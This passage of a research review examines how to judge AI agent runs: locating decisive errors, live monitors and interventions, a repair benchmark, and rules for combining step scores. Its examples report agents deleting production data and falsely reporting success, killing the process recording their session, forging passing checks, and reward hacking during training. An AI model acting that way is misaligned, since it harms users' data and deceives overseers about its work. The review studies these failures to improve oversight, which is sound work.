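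The evidence is also narrow. The 47 runs come from only 18 tasks, and both agents used the same tools and belong to the same model family. Only 74% of the runs that Shen and colleagues tried to replay matched the record, and the rest printed unpredictable values such as random tokens. The result may not apply to agents that send email, browse live websites or talk to customers, because they are much harder to return to an earlier state. Only one person took part, so the result also doesn't show that people in general name harmless steps.

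I still put considerable weight on the main finding, because the results agree across two agents and several raters, and the direct measurements don't depend on there being a single decisive step. A reader's label on a coding run is weak evidence about where the agent lost its chance of success.

Whether that matters depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to restart an agent or roll back its work needs to know how the chance of success changes during the run and whether the run is likely to fail at all. Claims such as "most of our failures come from bad planning" also need causal evidence, since a count of labeled planning errors may include many that the agent would have recovered from. A developer choosing what to fix can test a fix most directly by making it and rerunning the tasks, as Ma and colleagues did with the scrolling tool. Rerunning also works for habitual mistakes,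 which prefix values miss.

Other uses require only that the step was wrong. An auditor can establish from the transcript that the database agent deleted production data and then gave a false report, whatever the agent's chances of success were. Checking whether an agent followed a written policy and collecting examples of incorrect steps don't depend on those chances either. For these uses, a second reader and a quotation of the rule or evidence the step contradicts are more useful than thousands of restarts.

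## Can a model catch the mistake before it takes effect?

Unlike the judges described so far, which read complete runs, a monitor reads a run while the agent is still working, when there may be time to prevent the damage. In *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the monitor chooses after every step whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm, without seeing later steps or knowing how the run will end. In the database run, an alarm is useful once the agent connects to the wrong database at step 3 and before it deletes the table at step 7. An alarm at step 9, when the error message appears, is too late.

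Like the step-by-step judge, a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Each of the monitor's false alarms interrupts the agent, which slows it down and can make it fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

### When errors happen and when they show

Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, the lock-in and the first visible sign of trouble in 1,184 failed terminal runs. The median positions were step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign. Half of the runs had 27 steps or fewer.

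Zhao and colleagues measured the window for repairing the error within each run and found a median of one step. The median error (step 7) and the median lock-in (step 12) are five steps apart, because the run with the median error need not be the run with the median lock-in. Suppose three runs have errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 21. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 10, 1 and 1 steps, with a median of 1. The delay of "around ten steps" that Zhao and colleagues give between the error and its first sign also compares medians, so it too may differ from the typical delay within a run.

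The number of steps an agent has to recover from an error varies a lot. In 39% of runs, the error and the lock-in fell on the same step. In 44%, the agent had at least three steps, and in 239 runs (20%) it had more than ten.

An outside monitor may have more time than this, because some runs that had locked in could still have been repaired if someone had pointed out the mistake. A short window is a bigger problem when the next action is irreversible.

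Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information, or to acting on assumptions the agent could have checked. A monitor could often find the same information, so it might catch some of these errors before they take effect. However, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent repaired, typically within five steps. A monitor that stopped the agent at every error would interrupt most of the runs that were going to succeed.

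### Warnings from the first part of a run

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor. It read only the beginning of a run, without being told the outcome, and predicted whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 beginnings of different lengths from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The monitor's warnings were right 82% of the time, but it flagged only 18.2% of locked-in cases when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

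The requirements helped most with errors that look reasonable to someone who doesn't know what the task demands. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false assumptions. For obstacles in the environment, which usually show in the agent's behavior, it rose only from 38% to 42%. In the database run, a monitor given only the name "database clean-up" has little basis for flagging the production address.

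The monitor gave almost no advance warning. Its median lead time before lock-in was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point. But its task was to judge whether the run had already locked in, so an earlier warning counted as a mistake. A monitor that looked for unrepaired errors might do better.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to catch mistakes before they take effect, using 2,183 runs by web agents. Their statistical model uses signs such as repeated clicks, error messages and how much the agent's choice varies when it is asked ten times. For the training data, they compared labeling every step of a failed run as bad with labeling only the steps from the first critical error that the agent never corrects.

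With the same alarm threshold, monitors trained on the first kind of label stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while those trained on the second kind stopped about 28%. Labeling the whole run as bad trains the monitor to give high risk scores to good opening steps that also occur in successful runs. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the second kind, because labeling more steps as bad raises risk scores overall, and a higher threshold would offset some of that increase.

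The best monitors tested by Pan and colleagues caught about 44% of failures when they were allowed to stop at most 20% of successful runs, and 23% to 24% when the limit was 5%. Any stop between the critical error and the end of the run counted as a catch, so some may have come after the damage. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports catching 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm limit, but most of its agents were small models, and its failures include loops and cascading tool errors, which are relatively easy to see from outside.

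Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter monitor that raised an alarm on only 2.4% of good runs and named the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without this training, raised an alarm on 43.2% of good runs and named the step in 54.0% of failed ones. Both models were tested on AFTraj, where Xu and Gao found that a classifier reading a single turn could identify most inserted errors. On the natural failures in Who&When, the trained monitor scored 57.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 38.1%. But these percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, so they probably cover only the runs on which each model raised an alarm. If so, the trained monitor raised fewer alarms but didn't find more mistakes.

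Run length can make early warning look easier than it is. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical detectors on the first quarter of 376 coding runs. The score is how often a detector ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector that used run size and the dependencies between steps scored 0.742, but a more flexible model that used size alone scored 0.794. Failed runs in this set are shorter, and the size of the first quarter indicates how long the whole run will be. A live monitor wouldn't have that information, because it can't know when a quarter of the run has passed. On 660 customer-service runs, where size is a weak signal, no detector reached 0.70 even with the complete run.

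### When an alarm does more harm than good

Even an accurate alarm helps only if the agent responds well to it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, calculate the effect from three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without a monitor, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes with one, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. The success rate changes by

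$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, a small agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures. At those rates, interventions help only if the agent fails more than $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, of the time. The formula therefore predicts a 4.5 percentage point gain in its success rate. If the agent had failed only half of the tasks, the same rates would have lowered its success rate by 22 points.

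On question-answering tasks, the monitor separated failures from successes with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5% under the least harmful form of intervention. All the observed harm on these tasks came in the first two steps, when interventions interrupted agents that were about to answer correctly. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that predicting failures perfectly would have raised success rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

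The interventions were crude because they didn't tell the agent what was wrong. They either undid its last action and let it try again, or warned it that failure was likely. In the database run, such a warning might lead the agent to recheck the address, or to abandon a correct connection.

### Repairing a run with one action

*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark by Canale and Soulis, tests more specific corrections. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state of the shop, including every refund to the cent.

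In the first part of the benchmark, a model reads a whole run, is told that the run failed but not why, and must choose one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis rebuild the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions, as Shen and colleagues did, then execute the replacement and let the original agent continue alone. The model can't explain the problem to the agent, because the benchmark removes or shortens free text.

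An agent may also succeed on a second try without any help. Each repair therefore has a paired placebo, in which the agent restarts at the same step with its original action. The agent continues five times from each version. If $m$ of the five continuations succeed after the replacement and $n$ of the five succeed after the original action, the score in percentage points is

$$100 \times \frac{m-n}{5}.$$

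The placebo, which replayed the agent's own action at a random step, led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, that would look like a repair rate. After subtracting the placebo, the score was −0.6 points.

In the database run, suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time once it is connected to the test database. Replacing the wrong connection at step 3 would raise its success rate from 30% to 90%, a score of 60 points. Connecting to the test database at step 7, instead of deleting the table, could raise it from 0% to 90%, a score of 90 points. The score measures how well a repair works, so a later step can score higher than the original mistake.

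Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated, meaning it failed at least two of three attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five placebo replays. This left 62 runs averaging 66 steps. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points above the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's score rose to 47.4 with a larger reasoning budget, so the ranking partly reflects settings.

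Agreement with other models was a poor predictor of how well a model repaired runs. GPT-6 Astra picked the step that the other models chose most often in 87% of runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth on repair. There were five runs that no model repaired. Some failures may involve several independent mistakes, which one action can't fix.

### Stepping in before an irreversible action

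The second part of ReplayRCA tests live supervision. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task is complete, a supervisor receives the run so far and the agent's next action. It can let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it. The supervisor isn't told whether the run will fail, and Canale and Soulis mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures. They subtracted 5 points for every intervention.

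| Supervisor | Repair after the run, 62 failures | Live repair, same failures | False alarms, 25 successes | Net live score, all 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

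(The two repair columns leave out the 5-point charge.)

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, a far higher rate than Zhao and colleagues' monitor achieved. These supervisors knew the full task and had an average of 17 chances per run to step in, each just before an action that mattered. The runs were also selected for failures that the agent tended to repeat. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages explains the higher rate.

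GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at repairing finished runs but had the lowest live score. On the same 62 failures, its live repairs scored 14.5 points lower than its repairs of finished runs (95% interval, 5 to 23). For the other three models tested in both roles, the difference was not statistically significant. Sol usually detected that something was wrong, but 81% of its live interventions made the agent read a document or record, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early. The agent then had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake. In the database run, the equivalent would be making the agent reopen the configuration file at step 7 instead of connecting it to the test database.

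Allowing only one intervention per run makes this habit more harmful, since a real supervisor could ask the agent to check a document early and still block a bad refund later. Canale and Soulis also haven't tested Sol on finished runs with its choices limited to irreversible actions, which would be a fairer comparison. But 90% of its valid answers on finished runs already named such an action, so the limit probably explains little of the gap.

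False alarms did almost no damage in Canale and Soulis's experiments. Interventions on successful runs changed the success rate by at most 0.8 points, whereas Vasudev and colleagues saw large losses. One likely reason is that Canale and Soulis kept only successes that the agent repeated in at least four of five replays, so these runs were hard to disrupt. Their supervisors also supplied a specific action instead of a general warning.

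The agents were small models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but 210 attempts produced none that met their criteria, so it is unclear whether supervisors would do as well on the rarer mistakes of stronger agents. With about 20 more failures, the benchmark could reliably detect a 10-point difference between two of the leading models in the first part, but detecting smaller differences would require several hundred.

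Checking only irreversible actions requires fewer model calls, which can be expensive. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.2 monitor cost at least 1,103 times as much per decision as a small trained predictor. But the simulated shop identifies the irreversible actions in advance. In a terminal, the same command can delete a temporary file or a production table, so a supervisor, or an agent trained to pause before risky steps, would first have to recognize which uses are dangerous.

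## How much should one bad step count in the score of a whole run?

Developers who compare agents, choose among several attempts or train on past runs usually want one number per run. If a rater has judged each step separately, the developers have to combine those judgments, and the same judgments can produce a good score or a terrible one depending on the method they use.

Suppose a rater scores the ten steps of the database run, giving −1 to step 3, where the agent connected to the wrong database, −1 to step 7, where it deleted the table, and +1 to the other eight. (This rater lets the false report at step 10 pass.) The mean is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, which looks fairly good. The minimum is −1. Taking a product requires probabilities, so suppose the rater gives each +1 step a 95% chance of being right and each −1 step a 5% chance. The product is $0.95^8 \times 0.05^2$, or about 0.002. A rule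 that fails any run with severe harm fails this one because of step 7.

| Run | Mean | Minimum | Product | Severe-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps without a mistake | 1.0 | +1 | 0.60 | pass |
| Wrong connection at step 3, corrected before any deletion | 0.8 | −1 | 0.03 | pass |
| The database run | 0.6 | −1 | 0.002 | fail |
| The database run with ten extra harmless reads | 0.8 | −1 | 0.001 | fail |

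The mean is 0.8 both for an agent that caught its mistake in time and for one that looked around a little longer and then destroyed a production table. The mean also depends heavily on the labeling rules. Under AgentProcessBench's rule for inherited errors, steps 3 to 10 would all get −1, which would lower the mean of the database run to −0.6 but leave the minimum at −1.

### When each rule fits

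Adding or averaging the step scores makes sense when the steps are separate pieces of work. If an agent answers ten unrelated support tickets and gets two wrong, eight customers still have a good answer. The sum is better if the amount of work matters, and the mean is better if only its quality does.

Multiplying the step scores suits a chain in which every step must hold, such as a proof. *The Critical Horizon* gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable. On average 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Training on the sum of the step scores therefore favors chains that are mostly correct but still invalid. The paper proposes starting training with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving toward the product as the model improves.

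The product doesn't require the steps to be independent, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps were right:

$$\Pr[\text{all steps right}] = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ right}].$$

But this is the probability that the run contains no mistake. It equals the probability of success only if every mistake makes the run fail and nothing else can.

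Using the lowest step score or a veto suits irreversible harm, because careful steps elsewhere in the run can't restore a deleted table. But if steps are marked +1 or −1, a mistyped folder name lowers the minimum as much as the deletion does. A veto applies only to severe harm, and another rule scores the rest of the run, so someone has to write down in advance what counts as severe.

### Repaired mistakes and failures without one

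Agents often recover from mistakes. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, 343 succeeded despite a flagged mistake, about 30% of all successful runs. The minimum gives each of these runs the same score as the database run, and the product gives them close to the same score. The mean lowers the score slightly for the mistake, whether or not the agent repaired it.

A rater could remove repaired mistakes before combining the marks, but would then have to judge what happened to each error, and Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed poorly on that. Some scores are designed to count repairs against the agent. *AgentLens* (2026), which looks for coding runs that passed by luck, computes a weighted sum of four signals, one of which falls when the agent backtracks or blindly retries. That is reasonable for judging how orderly the work was, but an agent that notices it is in the wrong database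 should backtrack.

All of these rules do worse on failed runs without a single turning point. Rahman and colleagues' annotators marked no step in those runs as incorrect, so the mean and the minimum are both a perfect +1. Step marks therefore can't replace a check of the result, however they are combined.

### What happens to the rater's errors

Suppose a rater wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. A clean run of 100 steps then has one false alarm on average, which lowers its mean from 1.0 to 0.98. Under the minimum, one false alarm is enough to fail the run. If the errors are independent, the share of clean runs that fail is

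$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Raters' errors probably cluster, because a rater who misunderstands a task will misjudge several of its steps. Clustering lowers the share of clean runs that fail, since the same number of false alarms falls on fewer runs. If errors were independent, keeping that share at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about one step in 2,000. Checking fewer steps is easier. If only five of the 100 steps could do irreversible harm and the veto applies only to those, about 5% of clean runs would fail at a 1% false-alarm rate.

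Multiplying step scores magnifies small, consistent biases. Over 100 steps, a rater who gives each step 0.98 when the true score is 0.99 gets 0.13 for the whole run instead of 0.37. Long runs also get lower products than short runs of the same per-step quality, so a single pass threshold doesn't work for both.

The geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product, removes the effect of length. It also dilutes bad steps, though less than the ordinary mean does. If one step scores 0.05 and every other step scores 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.73 for a ten-step run and 0.96 for a 100-step run.

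Raters can also miss mistakes. If a rater overlooks the deletion at step 7, the mean of the database run rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the minimum stays at −1 because of step 3. But the run now passes the veto, which depended entirely on that one judgment.

### Experiments that compare the rules

The clearest evidence comes from training models to reason, where a bad rule gives the model something to exploit. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a process reward model scored each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning used the scores in one of two ways. The usual way credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The alternative, called min-form credit assignment, uses the lowest reward. If step $w$ has the lowest reward of $n$ steps, step $t$ gets

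$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

On the database run, the sum gives even the wrong connection at step 3 a credit of +4 ($-1+3-1+3$), because every later step except the deletion is positive. The min-form, with the deletion as the worst step, gives steps 1 to 7 a credit of −1 each and the last three 0. (Training compares these figures with those of other runs, so a positive credit doesn't always make a step more likely.) The min-form penalizes steps 1 and 2, which were fine, but padding the run with harmless reads no longer raises the score.

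The sum led to this kind of exploitation. The reward model gave high scores to steps in which the model being trained thought about the problem and low scores to incorrect attempts at solving it, so the model learned to write thinking steps without trying to solve the problem. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. With the min-form, the same model reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached when rewarded only for correct final answers.

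The min-form delayed the exploitation but didn't end it. Around update 270, the model began to give empty answers or replies such as "Thank you," which the reward model scored highly. An agent could similarly stop after step 2 of the database task, having accomplished nothing, and its minimum would be +1 because it had made no mistake. Cheng and colleagues got their best result, 53.3, by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

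Replacing the sum with a mean doesn't solve the problem either. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical multiple-choice questions, again with a reward model that scored each step. Training on the minimum step score raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Training on the mean lowered it by 0.9 points, even though the reward rose nearly to its maximum. A mean doesn't grow with length as a sum does, but a model can still raise it by surrounding a flawed step with safe ones.

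The differences are smaller when the score only selects among finished answers, because the model doesn't get thousands of attempts to exploit it. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested five rules for picking the best of eight answers to questions about images, and reported that the geometric mean came first or close to first throughout. In *SCAN* (2025), weighting each answer's vote by its minimum score worked better than taking the answer with the highest minimum.

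All of these experiments used reasoning problems with a definite answer, where one wrong step often ruins the result. Agents can look things up, test their work and undo much of what they did, so the advantage of the minimum may not carry over to them. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes the sum and the mean as the typical choices for scoring the runs of data-analysis agents.

*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) compared several rules for combining step scores into a run score, using agents that browse the web, call software services and work with operating systems and databases. A language model wrote roughly five criteria for each type of task and scored every step on each of them from 1 to 5. The run scores correlated with human rankings at 0.72 on average for the weighted mean and 0.74 for the geometric mean. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the difference is too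 small to show which rule is better.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when a run also had to reach a minimum score on every criterion. Without the minimum scores, a run could pass with the lowest mark for reasoning if it had top marks for searching and extracting information. The scoring methods ranked in the same order when their ratings were used for training. A small agent completed 24.3% of web tasks after training on ratings from the weighted mean, 25.1% with the geometric mean and 27.8% with the minimum scores. Ding recommends using the lowest step score as the score for the whole run in safety-critical tasks, but the main comparison doesn't include this method.

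### How people arrive at one grade

A person who reads a whole run and gives it one grade also combines the steps, but without a formula. Psychologists have studied something similar in how people remember unpleasant experiences. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

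Such results led to the peak-end rule, according to which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A related idea, duration neglect, is that the length of the experience has little influence on the judgment.

A rater who graded the database run this way would average the worst step, −1, and the last one, +1, and get 0. Ten extra harmless reads wouldn't change the score, which is an improvement on the mean. But a confident closing report would raise it a lot, and such a report is a poor guide to how the run went. Annotators labeled the last step correct in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs in Rahman and colleagues' data.

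We don't know whether people grade agent transcripts this way. The volunteers were judging their own pain, while someone grading a transcript can scroll back and check. None of the annotation studies described earlier reports testing this. A simple test would be to show raters the same run with and without a cheerful final message, or with and without extra harmless steps, and compare the grades.

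Model judges seem to trust what the agent writes about its own success. Sun and colleagues found that judges far more often accept a failed run that the agent declares complete than reject a good one. In a case from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. These errors may come more from believing the agent than from giving extra weight to the end of a run.

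### What a single pass mark hides

If the final tests check only the requested result, an agent can pass them and still have done damage during the run. Rahman and colleagues looked for such damage in all of their runs, including the successful ones. They used a language model to review each suspicious action, and it classified 65 as unsafe. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

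| Unsafe action | Number |
|---|---|
| Overwriting files | 19 |
| Deleting data | 17 |
| Destroying a database | 13 |
| Changing system controls | 6 |
| Killing processes | 6 |
| Other | 4 |

Between 3 and 14 of the successful runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. In one run that passed, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another run that passed, the agent killed the process that was recording its session.

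Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked their results, for example by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. This happened mostly on open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to expose it. They give no count, so it is unclear how common this was.

Combining the existing step labels more strictly would not have caught most of the unsafe actions. Annotators had labeled 54% of them as correct steps because the labels measure progress on the task, and clearing a directory does solve a shortage of disk space. All of the rules above count those steps in the agent's favor, so a veto on harm requires asking raters about harm separately.

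Some datasets record side effects separately from success. Lù and colleagues had experts judge each of 1,302 web runs on whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it kept repeating itself. An agent that buys the right product along with several others the user never asked for can then pass on the first question and fail on the second. *CUARewardBench* (2025) instead counts a run as successful only if it has no harmful side effects. This makes a pass safer to rely on, but a developer who sees only the pass mark can't tell a harmful run from an unfinished one. Sun and colleagues keep the pass mark and add two separate scores for successful runs, one for how well the actions matched the user's intent and one for wasted steps.

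Separate questions help only if the rater can answer them. Judging by the published rates, Lù and colleagues' experts flagged side effects in about 72 of the 1,106 runs in the test set. GPT-4o caught 92% of these, but only 7.7% of its flags were right, so it also flagged about three quarters of the harmless runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised far fewer false alarms, but 86% of its flags were wrong and it missed more than half of the real cases. Both models were much better at spotting repetition, with at least 79% of their flags right. This is probably because a loop is visible in the list of actions, while a side effect depends on what the user wanted.

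Newer models may well do better than these two, but with judges like them, an automatic veto would throw out many more good runs than harmful ones. A program can check tasks like the database clean-up more reliably by comparing the database before and after the run and reporting every change the user didn't ask for.

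## When does rating every step train better agents than rating the result?

A developer can train the database agent on a program's rating of the database after each run, or on ratings of all ten steps. Step ratings give more information about each run but take more work to produce. Researchers first compared the two methods on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and people can judge each step by reading it.

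### Two experiments in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a step that human annotators judged wrong.

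The outcome-based method trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and the process-based method trained it to imitate solutions written by people. Final-answer error was almost the same, at 23.5% with the outcome-based method and 22.3% with the process-based one, but reasoning error was 19.8% and 11.4%. In one example, the outcome-trained model correctly answered a problem about face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

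The gap in reasoning error is less certain than these figures suggest. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if we count only the errors that both annotators saw, but 31.7% and 18.0% if we count errors that either one saw. Imitation also gave the model a full worked solution for each problem, while the other method needed only a number, so the experiment didn't compare two ways of rating the same work.

In a second comparison from the same paper, closer to the question here, the team trained one reward model to predict at each step whether the final answer would be right, and another to predict whether all steps so far were right. Each reward model then picked the best of 96 solutions generated by the same model. The outcome-trained reward model's picks had a final-answer error of 14.8% and a reasoning error of 4.4%, compared with 14.1% and 3.5% for the step-trained one. The outcome-trained model's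 predictions agreed more often with human labels for the steps (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%). The team suspects this is because recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* tests harder problems and reports a clearer advantage for step labels. People working for OpenAI labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

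Those two reward models learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of training. The large step-trained model replaced the human labelers. Its step labels stopped at the first mistake, so they added only the location of that mistake to the information in its verdicts about whole solutions. Small reward models trained on the step labels still did clearly better, at every amount of data, than those trained on the verdicts.

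However, the OpenAI team didn't use the reward models to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment shows that step labels make a reward model better at choosing among solutions, but using that reward model in training might not make the solver better.

### Why mathematics is a favorable case

A wrong step in a mathematics problem usually makes the answer wrong, so training on answers also discourages wrong steps. The DeepMind team expects this link to be weaker outside mathematics, because a bad action can improve the result. One agent that Rahman and colleagues studied passed its task after clearing a directory that held the only copy of an experiment, so training on that result would encourage the deletion.

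Mathematics is also easy for step raters because everything they need is on the page and nothing outside it changes. In the database run, by contrast, the connection at step 3 looks fine to a rater who has not compared the address with the configuration file.

Interest in supervising the process came partly from AI safety, where Stuhlmüller and Byun discussed the idea in a 2022 blog post. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* cites them for the concern that training on results can produce strategies people find hard to understand. It also argues that training on results can reward tampering. For example, an assistant trained to maximize the satisfaction its users report could score well by steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters instead judge each action on its own, and training rewards the action only for that rating, the assistant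 gets no reward for later changes in its users.

If the database agent's reward depends on the project's checks, it can likewise increase that reward by editing the checks so that they pass. Step ratings remove this incentive unless the rater approves of the edit.

The argument works only if ratings don't depend on what happens after the action, and training doesn't credit an action with the ratings of later actions. The second condition matters because an agent credited with later ratings could gain by influencing the rater. The DeepMind team met it by treating each step as a separate episode. Raters must also understand the steps. A program can score a chip layout by its area and power consumption, but judging each placement takes an expert.

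### How much a result reveals about a step

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie) proves that, under certain conditions, rating only the result is statistically almost as good as rating every step. If a run's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, a learner that sees only the totals can search for step rewards that fit them, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals on enough receipts.

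This works only if the old runs cover what the new agent will do. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the old agent, which produced the data, reaches situation $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. Let $p_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the new agent. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{p_h(s,a)}{q_h(s,a)}.$$

If the new agent makes the correct connection in 90% of runs and the old one did so in 30%, the ratio for that action is 3. If the old agent never did, the ratio is infinite, and no number of old runs will show what the correct connection is worth. With $n$ runs of $H$ steps each, the error in the new agent's estimated performance is at most of the order

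$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For a fixed $C_{\text{sa}}$, runs that are twice as long require about eight times as many examples. That is a lot, but the growth isn't exponential.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It considers two hypotheses, that step $t$ was valid and that it was wrong, and assumes that everything after step $t$ works the same way under both. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the two hypotheses make the situation right after step $t$. Each later step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of that difference, because agents repair mistakes, run into unrelated trouble, or reach the same place by another route. By the end of the run, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$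 remains. Telling the hypotheses apart from results alone, with error probabilities that add up to at most $\epsilon$, therefore takes

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

runs. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound gives these numbers:

| Steps left after step $t$ | Runs needed, at least | Largest possible effect of the step on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
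| 10 | 24 | 9.3 points |
| 50 | 1,600 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 305,000 | 0.08 points |

With $\eta = 0.7$, a step 50 steps before the end would need about 450 million runs.

The last column follows from the same bound, since two success rates can differ by at most half the square root of $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$. This makes the result less alarming, because the steps that require enormous numbers of runs hardly affect whether this agent succeeds. These steps can still matter, because many small losses add up in a run that gets worse gradually, and a step can do harm that the success rate doesn't reflect.

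The effect of an early mistake on the result doesn't always fade, either. After the agent deletes the table, no later step can bring it back. If runs without the deletion seldom fail for other reasons, $\eta$ stays close to 1, and you can still tell from the result whether the agent deleted the table, even a hundred steps later.

The first bound is useful only if the coverage term $C_{\text{sa}}$ stays moderate as runs get longer, whereas *The Critical Horizon* deals with processes in which it grows exponentially. Language-model agents can easily fall into the second group. If the "situation" is the full transcript, two runs rarely share one, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that covering situations then means covering whole runs.

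Suppose the new agent makes a particular choice at each step with probability 0.9, and the old agent made it with probability 0.6. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5 for one step, about 58 for a sequence of ten and about 640 million for a sequence of fifty. But if all that matters is which database the agent is connected to and whether the table still exists, thousands of differently worded transcripts reduce to a few situations, and the ratio can stay small. An agent should therefore learn more from results on tasks that return repeatedly to the same few states than on open-ended research, where each run passes through different ones.

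Developers can also rate only some of the steps. In the example with $\eta = 0.9$, rating every twentieth step keeps each step within 20 steps of the next feedback and reduces the minimum number of runs from 305,000 to 67. *The Critical Horizon* proves that even spacing is best when every step blurs the signal equally. Otherwise, the ratings should be closer together where the signal fades fastest.

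### Step labels without people

Human step labels are too expensive for most training runs, so developers generate step labels automatically. One way is to restart the agent several times after each step, estimate the prefix value from these restarts (known as Monte Carlo continuations), and use the change in that value as the step's rating.

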